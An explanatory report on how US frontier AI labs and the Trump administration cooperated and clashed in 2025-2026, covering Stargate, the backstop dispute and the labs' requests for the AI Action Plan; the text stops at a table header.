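# US frontier AI labs and the Trump administration in 2025: cooperation, conflict and who steered whom

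## Who were the frontier labs, and what did the Trump administration want from AI?

Donald Trump began his second term on January 20, 2025. By then a few American companies were building the most capable AI systems in the world, and they planned to use chips, electricity and capital on a scale that few software businesses had needed. The new administration wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and it saw much of the Biden administration's AI policy as an obstacle. Over the following year the companies and the administration worked together on data centers, federal policy, government services and military contracts. They clashed over state AI laws, the sale of advanced chips abroad, and what government customers could do with the companies' models. Which side steered the other remains disputed.

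### The five labs

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. In January 2025 the United States had five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta.

OpenAI, the best known of the five labs, sold subscriptions to its chatbot ChatGPT and charged software developers for access to the underlying models. Microsoft was its main backer and supplied much of its computing power. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, sold its Claude models mostly to businesses, and its largest corporate investors were Amazon and Google. Google funded its own Gemini models from advertising and designed its own AI chips, so it relied less than the others on outside investors and chipmakers. Meta also used advertising revenue to fund its Llama models, which anyone could download and run. Elon Musk had founded xAI, the youngest lab, in 2023 with money from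 private investors, and its chatbot, Grok, reached the public mainly through his social network X.

None of the five depended on federal contracts. Washington mattered to them mostly because of what they needed to grow, and three of them described those needs after the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for comments on a planned AI policy in February 2025. Just Security summarized the replies. Anthropic wanted a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, and warned that developers might otherwise move model training to authoritarian countries. OpenAI asked for special zones with tax incentives, faster permits and partial exemptions from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Google wanted consistent federal and state incentives for the electric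 grid. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, asked for faster federal permits for data centers and energy projects, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance*.

Such a wish list probably overstates how much the companies depend on the federal government, since companies ask for things they would like as well as things they need. States and localities also control much of the permitting for power lines and buildings, which limits what a friendly president can deliver. Still, the companies' agreement about power suggests that this need is real, because a lab with billions of dollars can buy chips but can't get a missing transmission line built with money alone.

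Google and Meta also had reason to care who ran the government because both faced federal antitrust suits. A federal judge had ruled in August 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, and the Justice Department was seeking remedies. The Federal Trade Commission's suit over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp was heading for trial. Musk owned a lab and, early in the term, also led the Department of Government Efficiency, which Just Security describes as an unofficial federal body.

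### The officials

Of the six officials important to this report, three worked on AI policy in the White House or closely with it, one ran the department that controls chip exports, and two ran the military's dealings with the labs.

| Official | Office | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | White House special advisor for AI and crypto (the "AI czar") | PayPal executive, founder of the software company Yammer, venture capitalist |
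| Michael Kratsios | Director of OSTP | White House chief technology officer in Trump's first term |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior White House policy advisor on AI | Partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |
| Howard Lutnick | Secretary of Commerce | Head of the Wall Street firm Cantor Fitzgerald |
| Pete Hegseth | Secretary of Defense | Army National Guard officer, then Fox News host |
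| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense and the Pentagon's chief technology officer | Chief business officer of Uber |

Sacks had the most public role of the six. Microsoft had bought Yammer for $1.2 billion in 2012, and Sacks then founded Craft Ventures and invested in Musk's companies, including SpaceX, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar*. He held the part-time post as a special government employee, a status that allowed 130 days of service, and gave up the title in March 2026 after using them up, according to Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026). He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. His influence seems to have outlasted the title, because CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a top Trump adviser on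 AI in September 2026.

On October 4, 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the next AI czar. Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* that Clayton would also lead a new White House "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI. Michael also joined the force.

### The change of policy

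Trump inherited an AI policy based on Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. Its most direct demand on the frontier labs was that they report to the Secretary of Commerce about their powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president call on private industry for national defense. Companies would have to describe their training runs and the security around them, and say who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) and how the companies protected those weights. They would also have to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, such as help someone build a biological weapon. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Owners of very large computing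 clusters also had to report them.

Trump revoked the order on the first day of the term through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which canceled 78 orders and memoranda, most of them unrelated to AI. In a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, Trump attributed the revocation to *Initial Rescissions*, though accounts of the period often credit the AI order he signed three days later.

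The repeal changed less for the labs than its symbolism suggests. In *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation judged the immediate impact to be limited and pointed out that Commerce had proposed a rule to put the reporting duty into effect but had never made it final. The government's AI Safety Institute, which tests models, also survived, because Commerce had created it under older powers. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had joined a coalition of more than 45 organizations asking Congress to give the institute a permanent legal basis. The administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Another Biden order, on building AI infrastructure, stayed in force until July 23, 2025, according to the legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

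Trump set the new direction in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which he signed on January 23. The order made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It gave the AI czar, the president's science adviser and the national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan, which became the AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. The same three were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that stood in the way of the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions.

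Trump did not define dominance or say how to measure it. This mattered later, because people who wanted American chips in every country's data centers and people who wanted to keep those chips out of China could both cite the order. Trump also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which is a slightly odd demand to make of the labs' products in an order about removing barriers.

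Vice President JD Vance gave the policy its fullest early statement on February 11, 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. The transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), shows a speech built on four promises:

- American AI would remain the world's standard, and the United States the preferred partner of other countries.
- The administration would avoid excessive regulation, which Vance said could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
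- American AI would be free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship.
- AI policy would favor workers, and AI would make people more productive without replacing them.

The most widely repeated line from Vance's speech was "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said that reliable power plants and chip factories would win it instead. Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, noted that he also refused to sign the summit's final statement. In *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Hodges (2025) approvingly quoted Vance's caveat that none of this meant that "all concerns about safety go out the window".

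In the speech, Vance gave the big AI companies only qualified support. He said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation are very often those who already dominate a market, and that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. He promised "big tech" and "little tech" a level playing field. He also committed the administration to protecting American AI and chips from theft and to blocking the routes by which adversaries might obtain dangerous capabilities. So the administration wanted fewer rules for AI developers, but it also wanted four things from them: American data centers, American chips, politically acceptable models and a united front against China.

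The administration's public statements on AI safety had become less uniform by 2026. In June, Michael called the weaponization of models concerning and said AI companies had a duty to prevent it (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Trump's position changed little; in September he promised not to let AI development slow down and called the fear that a superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax (CBS News, *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*).

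### Preemption, export controls and procurement

Three areas of law account for most of the dealings between the labs and the government.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress can preempt state rules by passing a statute, and federal agencies sometimes can where Congress has given them the power. A president cannot do it with an executive order alone. The question became urgent because states had begun regulating AI while Congress had not. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) counts one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. A company that sells one model across the whole country may therefore face dozens of different sets of rules. Google and OpenAI both asked for preemption in March 2025. The usual objection is that if Congress removes the state rules and writes none of its own, there are no rules. Opponents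 raised this objection to the moratorium, a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and Congress rejected it.

Export controls are federal limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of Lutnick's Commerce Department, administers them, chiefly by requiring sellers to obtain a license before shipping. Nvidia is the leading seller of the chips at issue, which are specialized processors used to train and run AI models. Most frontier labs buy these chips, so the controls affect them indirectly. Strict controls can help the labs by holding back Chinese competitors, but may hurt them by restricting where American companies build data centers overseas. Days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a new control that placed restrictions on most countries by default.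 The labs wanted different things from export controls. Google objected to the burden on American cloud companies, while Anthropic was more worried about smuggling to China.

The White House budget office sets the general rules for how federal agencies use AI and for procurement, meaning how they buy it. Executive Order 14179 gave the office 60 days to revise the Biden-era rules, which had restricted AI that could affect people's rights or safety. The office issued the replacements, memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22, in April 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*.

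Some government contracting terms are easy to misread. A contract ceiling is the most a contract may pay, and the money committed can be far less. For example, an agency might sign a contract with a $100 million ceiling and begin by ordering $2 million of work. A usage policy is a lab's rules on what customers may do with its models. Most customers accept these rules without much thought, but a military may not want a supplier to decide which lawful military operations the software will support. A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from certain government work.

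### Three explanations

Three explanations of the relationship compete.

*State direction* holds that the government set the labs' direction and could make them follow it. If that is right, we would expect the labs to have complied even when they disagreed.

*Corporate capture* holds that the labs shifted public policy away from the public's interest and toward their own. If so, we would expect policy to have followed the industry's wishes even when they conflicted with the stated aims of the officials in charge.

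*A bargain* means that each side gave something the other wanted, and could have withheld it. We would then expect to see exchanges, and trouble when one side stopped giving what the other wanted.

Much of what happened in early 2025 is consistent with all three accounts. The labs wanted faster permits and Trump wanted data centers, so faster permits would have followed under any of them. The useful evidence comes from cases in which the two sides wanted different things, though even these need careful interpretation. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that in the fall of 2026 Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government. This threat is evidence of state direction only if the companies then gave way, because an official has little reason to threaten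 companies that already do as they are told.

Judging whether the labs captured the administration means comparing its policies with what officials had said they wanted. In his Paris speech, Vance had promised a level field for small companies, chips kept from adversaries and a seat at the table for workers. Capture is also harder to judge because the five labs did not act as a bloc. The administration could have had a working bargain with OpenAI in the same month that it was trying, and failing, to direct Anthropic.

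## What was Stargate, and what did the government contribute to it?

Stargate was a plan to build data centers for OpenAI and was the first big AI announcement of Trump's second term. On January 21, 2025, the day after the inauguration, Trump appeared at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle. He introduced Stargate as a new American company that would invest at least $500 billion and create "over 100,000 American jobs almost immediately", according to Just Security.

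OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) set out the terms the same day. The partners intended to spend $500 billion over four years and to begin deploying $100 billion of it immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, would put up the first equity. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, and Son became chairman. Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia and Arm joined as technology partners.

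None of this was public money. *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?* (Nolan, 2025) describes the first $100 billion as private capital. Some of it may not have been new, because Son had already promised in December 2024 to invest $100 billion in the United States over four years (Boak and Miller, 2025, *Trump holds first news conference, announcing major AI investment*). New presidents often announce projects like this alongside private firms, with mixed results. Semafor's *Trump announces $500B AI investment alongside OpenAI, Softbank, and Oracle* (2025) cites the $10 billion Foxconn factory in Wisconsin that Trump announced in 2017, most of which never came about.

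### The Texas site

Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, began well before Trump took office. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) dates the start of construction to the second quarter of 2024. The developer, Crusoe, applied to Texas for a permit to build a 360-megawatt power plant there five months before the White House event and received it six days later, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The first two buildings started to go up in September.

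Ellison told the White House audience that ten data centers were already under construction in Texas (Gerut, 2025, *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project*). He appears to have counted planned buildings, since Crusoe did not start the third and fourth until March 2025, according to Cleanview.

In March 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate. Talks between the two companies failed later that year, and Trump's election gave OpenAI a chance to revive the plan with other partners, according to an account that BeBeez republished. All three executives at the White House credited Trump with helping to make the project possible. They may be partly right, because a company deciding whether to commit tens of billions of dollars to buildings that will open in 2028 has good reason to care whether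 the president supports data centers. But the Abilene site already had its permit, its developer and its first walls under Biden, so Trump's election at most affected how far the partners were willing to expand.

### Musk's attack

Elon Musk disputed the announcement almost at once, writing on X that "they don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". Altman replied that Musk was wrong and invited him to visit the site in Texas. He added that what is great for the country is not always best for Musk's companies, and that he hoped Musk would mostly put America first. Musk then called Altman a liar, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk and tech leader Sam Altman get into war of words*.

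Musk had a point about SoftBank. Fortune (2025) put the company's cash at about $30 billion, far short of the $100 billion promised. That doesn't settle the matter, because SoftBank could also borrow or sell assets, and "secured" could mean several things. Later events partly support Musk. SoftBank had taken financial responsibility for the whole venture, but construction went ahead largely with other companies' money. Under the plans announced in 2025, SoftBank will own the computing hardware at only two of the seven American sites, and Oracle will own it at the other five.

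Musk had a conflict of interest, because his own lab competed with OpenAI and he was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a for-profit company. He also had a White House office and email address as head of the Department of Government Efficiency, and Data Center Dynamics remarked that it was unusual for a prominent official to dispute the president's flagship announcement. Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, answered that Americans should take the word of Trump and the CEOs, and an unnamed Trump ally accused Musk of abusing his closeness to the president, Fortune reported.

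Leavitt offered no evidence about the funding in her answer. If the government had been directing the project or paying for it, it would presumably have had figures to cite. The quarrel also shows that the labs had no single channel to the White House. Musk had the best access of any lab owner in January 2025, and he could embarrass a competitor's project but could not stop it.

### Who owned Stargate

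The partners did not disclose ownership shares in January. Introl's *What $500 billion in AI infrastructure actually looks like* (2025), a blog post from a data center contractor, put SoftBank's and OpenAI's shares at 40 percent each, for contributions of $19 billion apiece. Those figures deserve caution because the joint company probably never did much. According to press accounts summarized in Particle's *Stargate AI Buildout Stumbles as Partner Disputes Drag On*, the venture had no staff or dedicated leader and had not broken ground on any project after months of argument over who would own and control the data centers.

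The partners' description of Stargate also changed, from "a new company" in January to OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform" by September 2025, when SoftBank (2025) and its partners announced five more sites. By then, the technology writer Siegler had concluded that Stargate existed only in name. OpenAI also used the name for projects abroad, including Stargate UAE.

In practice, Stargate is a brand for a set of separate contracts. A developer such as Crusoe or Vantage puts up the buildings, Oracle or SoftBank owns the chips inside, and OpenAI pays to use them. The largest contract, between OpenAI and Oracle, is worth more than $300 billion over five years. If OpenAI can't keep paying, the losses fall first on Oracle, the developers and their lenders. The federal government owns no stake in any of these arrangements.

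### What the government supplied

The White House gave Stargate publicity, which had some commercial value. Oracle's shares rose 7 percent on the day of the announcement. Publicity may also help a loss-making company persuade lenders that its plans are serious, though nobody can measure that effect.

Trump also promised to help with emergency declarations, so that the data centers could get enough electricity. In their later site announcements, neither OpenAI nor SoftBank credited an emergency declaration with moving a site forward. States made many of the decisions that sped up or held up the projects:

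- Texas approved the Abilene power plant in 2024. In November 2026 it permitted a 2,582-megawatt gas plant for the site in Shackelford County, after a two-month pause in such approvals, as Thomas (2026) reported in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*.
- New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to the Doña Ana County site in March 2026.
- Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centers.

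The administration did try to change federal rules in the companies' favor. In October 2025 OpenAI praised the Energy Department for asking federal regulators to write standard rules for connecting large users to the grid. Such rules would help any company building a large data center.

The government later contributed federal land, which matters more. A week before he left office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease sites for data centers. Trump's Energy Department kept the idea and published a list of 16 sites in 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. One was a former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, in Pike County, Ohio. The department announced in March 2026 that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, would redevelop it. In August OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there for 20 years.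 One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to OpenAI (2026), SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus, partly on private land and partly on land the Energy Department controls, and OpenAI will start paying for each part only when it is finished.

The administration also helped obtain money for the Ohio project. Japan agreed to invest $550 billion in the United States as part of a trade deal, and $33.3 billion of that will pay for 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation at Portsmouth, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). The investment costs the federal budget nothing, but it differs from ordinary private investment because it came out of a negotiation between governments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Trump's trade policy for it.

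In return, the administration wanted the companies to protect household electricity bills. SB Energy is paying $4.2 billion for new transmission lines under what the Energy Department calls the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The head of the local utility's parent company said the investment would not have been possible without the partnership between the administration, SoftBank and the utility. He had an obvious reason to praise his partners, but the claim is more believable in Ohio than in Texas, because in Ohio the government controlled something the companies needed and could have leased it to someone else.

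The U.S. Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* describes a $26.5 billion loan package that the department closed in February 2026 for two electric utilities, Georgia Power and Alabama Power. None of the seven Stargate sites is in Georgia or Alabama. Local governments may give OpenAI's landlords more direct help than the federal government does. Under draft terms that Pike County (2026) published in November, each data center building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. SB Energy would instead pay local schools and governments $1.5 billion if it builds all 17 buildings, and less if it builds fewer.

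### Promise and delivery

By September 2025 the partners had reported nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. They said they would secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of the year. They seem to have fallen short. According to accounts Particle summarized, the total was about 7.5 gigawatts, and OpenAI filled the gap with last-minute capacity from Amazon and Google.

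Planned capacity kept growing. In April 2026 Epoch AI found activity at all seven American sites, with more than 9 gigawatts planned in total. The table adds details about individual sites from later pages by Epoch AI and Thomas.

| Site | Construction began | Planned gigawatts | Owner of the hardware | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Q2 2024 | 1.2 | Oracle | 0.3 gigawatts running (April 2026) |
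| Shackelford County, Texas | Q3 2025 | 2.0 | Oracle | Under construction; gas plant permitted (November 2026) |
| Milam County, Texas | Q3 2025 | 1.2 | SoftBank | Under construction, no computing power online (July 2026) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Q4 2025 | 2.2 | Oracle | Under construction (September 2026) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Q4 2025 | 1.4 | Oracle | Foundation work (April 2026) |
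| Lordstown, Ohio | Q4 2025 | Under 0.3 | SoftBank | Some land cleared (April 2026) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Q1 2026 | 1.3 | Oracle | Foundation work (April 2026) |

About 3 percent of the promised 10 gigawatts was running fifteen months after the announcement. Epoch AI first estimated 0.6 gigawatts at Abilene and halved the figure within a week. Crusoe finished the first two Abilene buildings in a year, faster than any project Cleanview had measured, but the next two, due in March 2026, were still not online in June. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the site, and Microsoft took the space. Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, which had no White House launch, passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026.

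Data centers of this size take years to build, so it would be unfair to call Stargate a failure on these numbers. Epoch AI expects five of the seven sites to be finished in late 2028, within the four years the partners gave themselves.

The dollar figures are harder to check because the partners count planned investment, not money spent. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects a capital cost of $32.5 billion for 857 megawatts of computing power, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the part of Abilene running in April 2026 would have cost roughly $11 billion. Spending on half-finished buildings and equipment orders would add to this, perhaps a lot. Even so, the total is hard to reconcile with $100 billion deployed "immediately".

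The Ohio lease would roughly double the planned total, and the campus alone has a reported price approaching $500 billion, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks For $500B Data Center Campus On Federal Land*. OpenAI did not use the name Stargate when it announced the lease, so whether Ohio counts toward the January 2025 promise depends on how one classifies the project. The first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028. OpenAI expects the project to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 permanent ones. The partners had earlier forecast more than 25,000 on-site jobs at the Oracle sites. Stargate did not create the 100,000 jobs that Trump said would appear "almost immediately", though it may yet reach that number if one counts suppliers and construction crews.

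### The backstop dispute

By the fall of 2025, investors were asking how OpenAI would pay for its computing plans. Altman said the company had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, far more than for Stargate alone, and expected to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion.

On October 27, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent Michael Kratsios at OSTP a long list of proposals, some of which built on the company's March submission. The letter, Lehane (2025), included two separate requests for financial help. The first was to expand the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit Congress had created to bring chip factories back to the United States, to cover grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centers. This would have helped OpenAI's own projects directly. The second was for grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans and loan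 guarantees for manufacturers of things like transformers, cables, copper and electrical steel. Lehane suggested paying for some of this under the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used to demand reports from the labs.

The rest of the letter was mostly about power and permits. Lehane wanted a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, and pointed out that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 while the United States had added 51. He also proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government would build secure data centers for defense and intelligence work.

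Few people outside the industry paid attention until November 5, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke at a Wall Street Journal conference. She said OpenAI was seeking bank, private equity and "maybe even governmental" support, according to Tom's Hardware, and described a backstop, or guarantee, that would make the financing possible. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar answered "Exactly", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

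With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. Lenders then charge less interest and lend more against the same assets. A bank that would lend $60 against $100 of chips might lend $80 with a guarantee. Friar named both advantages. A guarantee costs taxpayers nothing if the borrower succeeds but could cost them an enormous amount if it fails, whereas a tax credit costs the Treasury money either way.

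Friar backtracked the same day, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that she had meant government and industry should build industrial capacity together. On November 6 David Sacks, the AI czar, posted that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that the country had at least five major frontier model companies, so if one failed, others would take its place, The Edge Singapore reported. Altman wrote later that day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that it should fail if it got things wrong. He confirmed that OpenAI had talked with the government about loan guarantees for American chip factories, though it had not formally applied for any, according to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025).

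Sacks had refused a bailout, meaning a rescue after a company gets into trouble, while Friar had described a guarantee agreed in advance. On November 7, unnamed officials ruled out that kind of financial backstop for AI companies too and said there were no plans to consider one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). None of these statements rejected the tax credit or the loans for manufacturers. Altman continued to defend the tax credit, calling it "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI" in a post that LexisNexis quoted.

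Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, did not accept the distinction. In a November 18 letter to Sacks and Kratsios (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), she wrote that OpenAI had asked for guarantees and grants under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its commercial data centers. Warren was right about the tax credit, which would have subsidized those data centers. Her claim about the guarantees went further than Lehane's text, which asked for them on behalf of manufacturers. She also worried more broadly that OpenAI might entangle itself so deeply with the government and the economy that a rescue would become unavoidable. Sacks's refusal came in a good year and can't rule that out.

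The episode is some evidence against corporate capture. OpenAI had shared a stage with Trump, yet when one of its executives suggested a federal guarantee, the White House turned it down within two days. But refusing was easy because the idea was unpopular and OpenAI had already disowned it.

OpenAI's Ohio campus eventually got a backstop from Nvidia, which will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and provide credit support for the land, power and buildings needed for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia has also reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears, and to pay up to $105 billion if the campus then sells for less than its value (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Nvidia has a reason to take that risk because the campus will use only its chips.

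## What did the labs ask for in the AI Action Plan, and what did they get?

OpenAI sent OSTP its first list of requests in March 2025, seven months before Lehane's letter to Kratsios, while the White House was deciding what to put in its AI Action Plan. Anthropic, Google and Meta also sent lists. The White House published the plan on July 23.

### The consultation

OSTP asked for comments on February 6, 2025, two weeks after Trump ordered the plan, and accepted them until March 15. It allowed comments on any AI topic but listed some of interest, including data centers, chips, open-source development and procurement, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Seeks Public Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025). A week after the deadline, the law firm Mintz (2025) put the number of comments at 8,755. The government published 10,068 after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions, according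 to *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, a web page from NITRD, a federal computing research program.

In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to identify who sent each comment and put the sender in one of three groups: large technology firms, smaller technology firms and their investors, or civil society. They also had it assign each comment two "worldviews" from a list of six, such as "Accelerationist", which favors speed and few rules, and "Public Interest AI", which reflects concern about rights and fair treatment. The researchers then read 45 submissions closely themselves, including all 16 from large technology firms.

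Those 16 comments compare with 249 from smaller technology firms and 9,318 from civil society. Gemini discarded the remaining 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague.

Carvão and colleagues found that the technology companies generally wanted American leadership, light regulation and federal preemption of state laws, but disagreed about much else. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, while Microsoft and IBM said more about trust and documentation. Anthropic was unusual in arguing for safety. Civil society groups were more concerned with accountability, civil liberties and harm. The model the researchers used found only one worldview in 463 of the civil society comments, and the most common complaint in these was that AI companies had stolen creative work.

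The researchers' civil society group includes private individuals, trade associations and companies outside the technology industry, such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase, so the figure of 9,318 is not a count of public-interest organizations.

The worldview labels are less reliable than the head count. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo assigned the same sender type about 99 percent of the time but the same worldview only about 85 percent of the time, and both models can be wrong even when their labels match. The researchers also told Gemini to label any comment that stressed American leadership in a global race a "National Security Hawk", but a company replying to a request about American dominance would probably mention the race whatever it believed. Gemini's filter also removed some comments that expressed plain opposition, including one that called AI a "huckster scam", because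 they offered no usable proposal.

The commenters chose to write in, so their comments are not the representative snapshot of American opinion that Carvão and colleagues call them. The paper also misquotes Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse" the export control regime; the company wrote "significantly harm". The paper has not gone through formal review, and Carvão and colleagues finished it in June, before anyone outside the government could check the comments against the plan.

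Large technology firms sent fewer than two in every thousand of the comments the researchers kept. If the White House had given every comment equal weight, the plan would probably have contained much more about accountability and artists' rights.

### The labs' requests

OpenAI's 15-page submission, Lehane (2025), made the widest set of requests. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills that year and wanted federal law to override state rules on the security of frontier models. In return, the labs would cooperate voluntarily with federal testers. It also wanted the government to defend AI companies' use of copyrighted material. OpenAI wrote that FedRAMP, the security review that cloud software must pass before federal agencies can use it, took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial reviews. It proposed a faster route, quicker security clearances for the labs, and federal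 money for custom models trained on classified data.

OpenAI also wanted public finance for data centers. It listed a sovereign wealth fund, "government offtake and guarantees", tax credits and loans as ways to bring enough capital into American AI infrastructure. An offtake guarantee is a promise to buy what a project produces, in this case computing power, not to repay its lenders. But Lehane also wanted the tax credits and loans to provide "credit enhancement", which makes a borrower safer to lend to, and a loan guarantee is a standard way of doing that. When Altman wrote in November that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers, either the company had changed its mind or he was defining "guarantees" narrowly.

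Anthropic (2025) based its ten-page submission on a forecast that AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. If so, the government would need to find out quickly what new models could do, help the labs stop foreign spies from stealing them, and make sure the country had enough electricity. Anthropic estimated that training one frontier model would take about 5 gigawatts by 2027. Five labs training one model each would then need 25 gigawatts, plus the power to run the models for customers, which helps explain the company's 50-gigawatt target.

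Anthropic wanted the government to keep its AI Safety Institute and give the institute's testers access to classified computers. To support this, it reported that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at assisting with parts of biological weapons development. It had also tested R1, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the person asking was plainly malicious. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* compared Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, because the company presented AI risks to a skeptical administration as national security issues.

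On procurement, the same submission proposed that officials find every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and give those employees AI tools for it. Anthropic also wanted the White House to encourage labs to disclose more about how they develop, test and secure their models. The submission did not mention copyright or preemption.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) is closer to a conventional corporate wish list. Google wanted federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, legal protection for training on publicly available material, and an easier way to challenge patents the government had granted by mistake. It argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse a model. It opposed disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets and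 wanted agencies to avoid special purchasing requirements "just because a system includes AI components".

Meta concentrated on open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. It warned that export controls on them would let Chinese companies set the world's standard, according to Platformer, which noted that Meta didn't mention that researchers had already used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* reports that Meta also urged federal agencies to use open models and asked for an executive order declaring that training on public data is legal. Like OpenAI and Google, Meta favored preemption. Musk's xAI does not appear on the Harvard researchers' list of large technology firms that commented.

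Some of these requests were incompatible. Meta wanted no limits on exporting open models, while Anthropic wanted limits on exporting the weights of certain powerful ones. Anthropic also wanted more disclosure, whereas Google worried about too much. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips, but OpenAI wanted more countries to have easy access to them.

### The plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is a 28-page document signed by Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, an OSTP adviser, as its main staff drafter. Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) outlines the plan's three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Hujber put the number of federal actions at more than 90. All are recommendations to agencies, so the plan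 itself changed no law. Trump signed three executive orders the same day, including one to build AI infrastructure faster and one to promote exports of American AI. The International Trade Administration (2025) was carrying out the export order by October.

The table compares 11 of the labs' requests with the text of the plan. The last column gives the administration's position before the labs submitted their requests.

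| Request | Who made it | What the plan contained | Result | Administration's earlier position |
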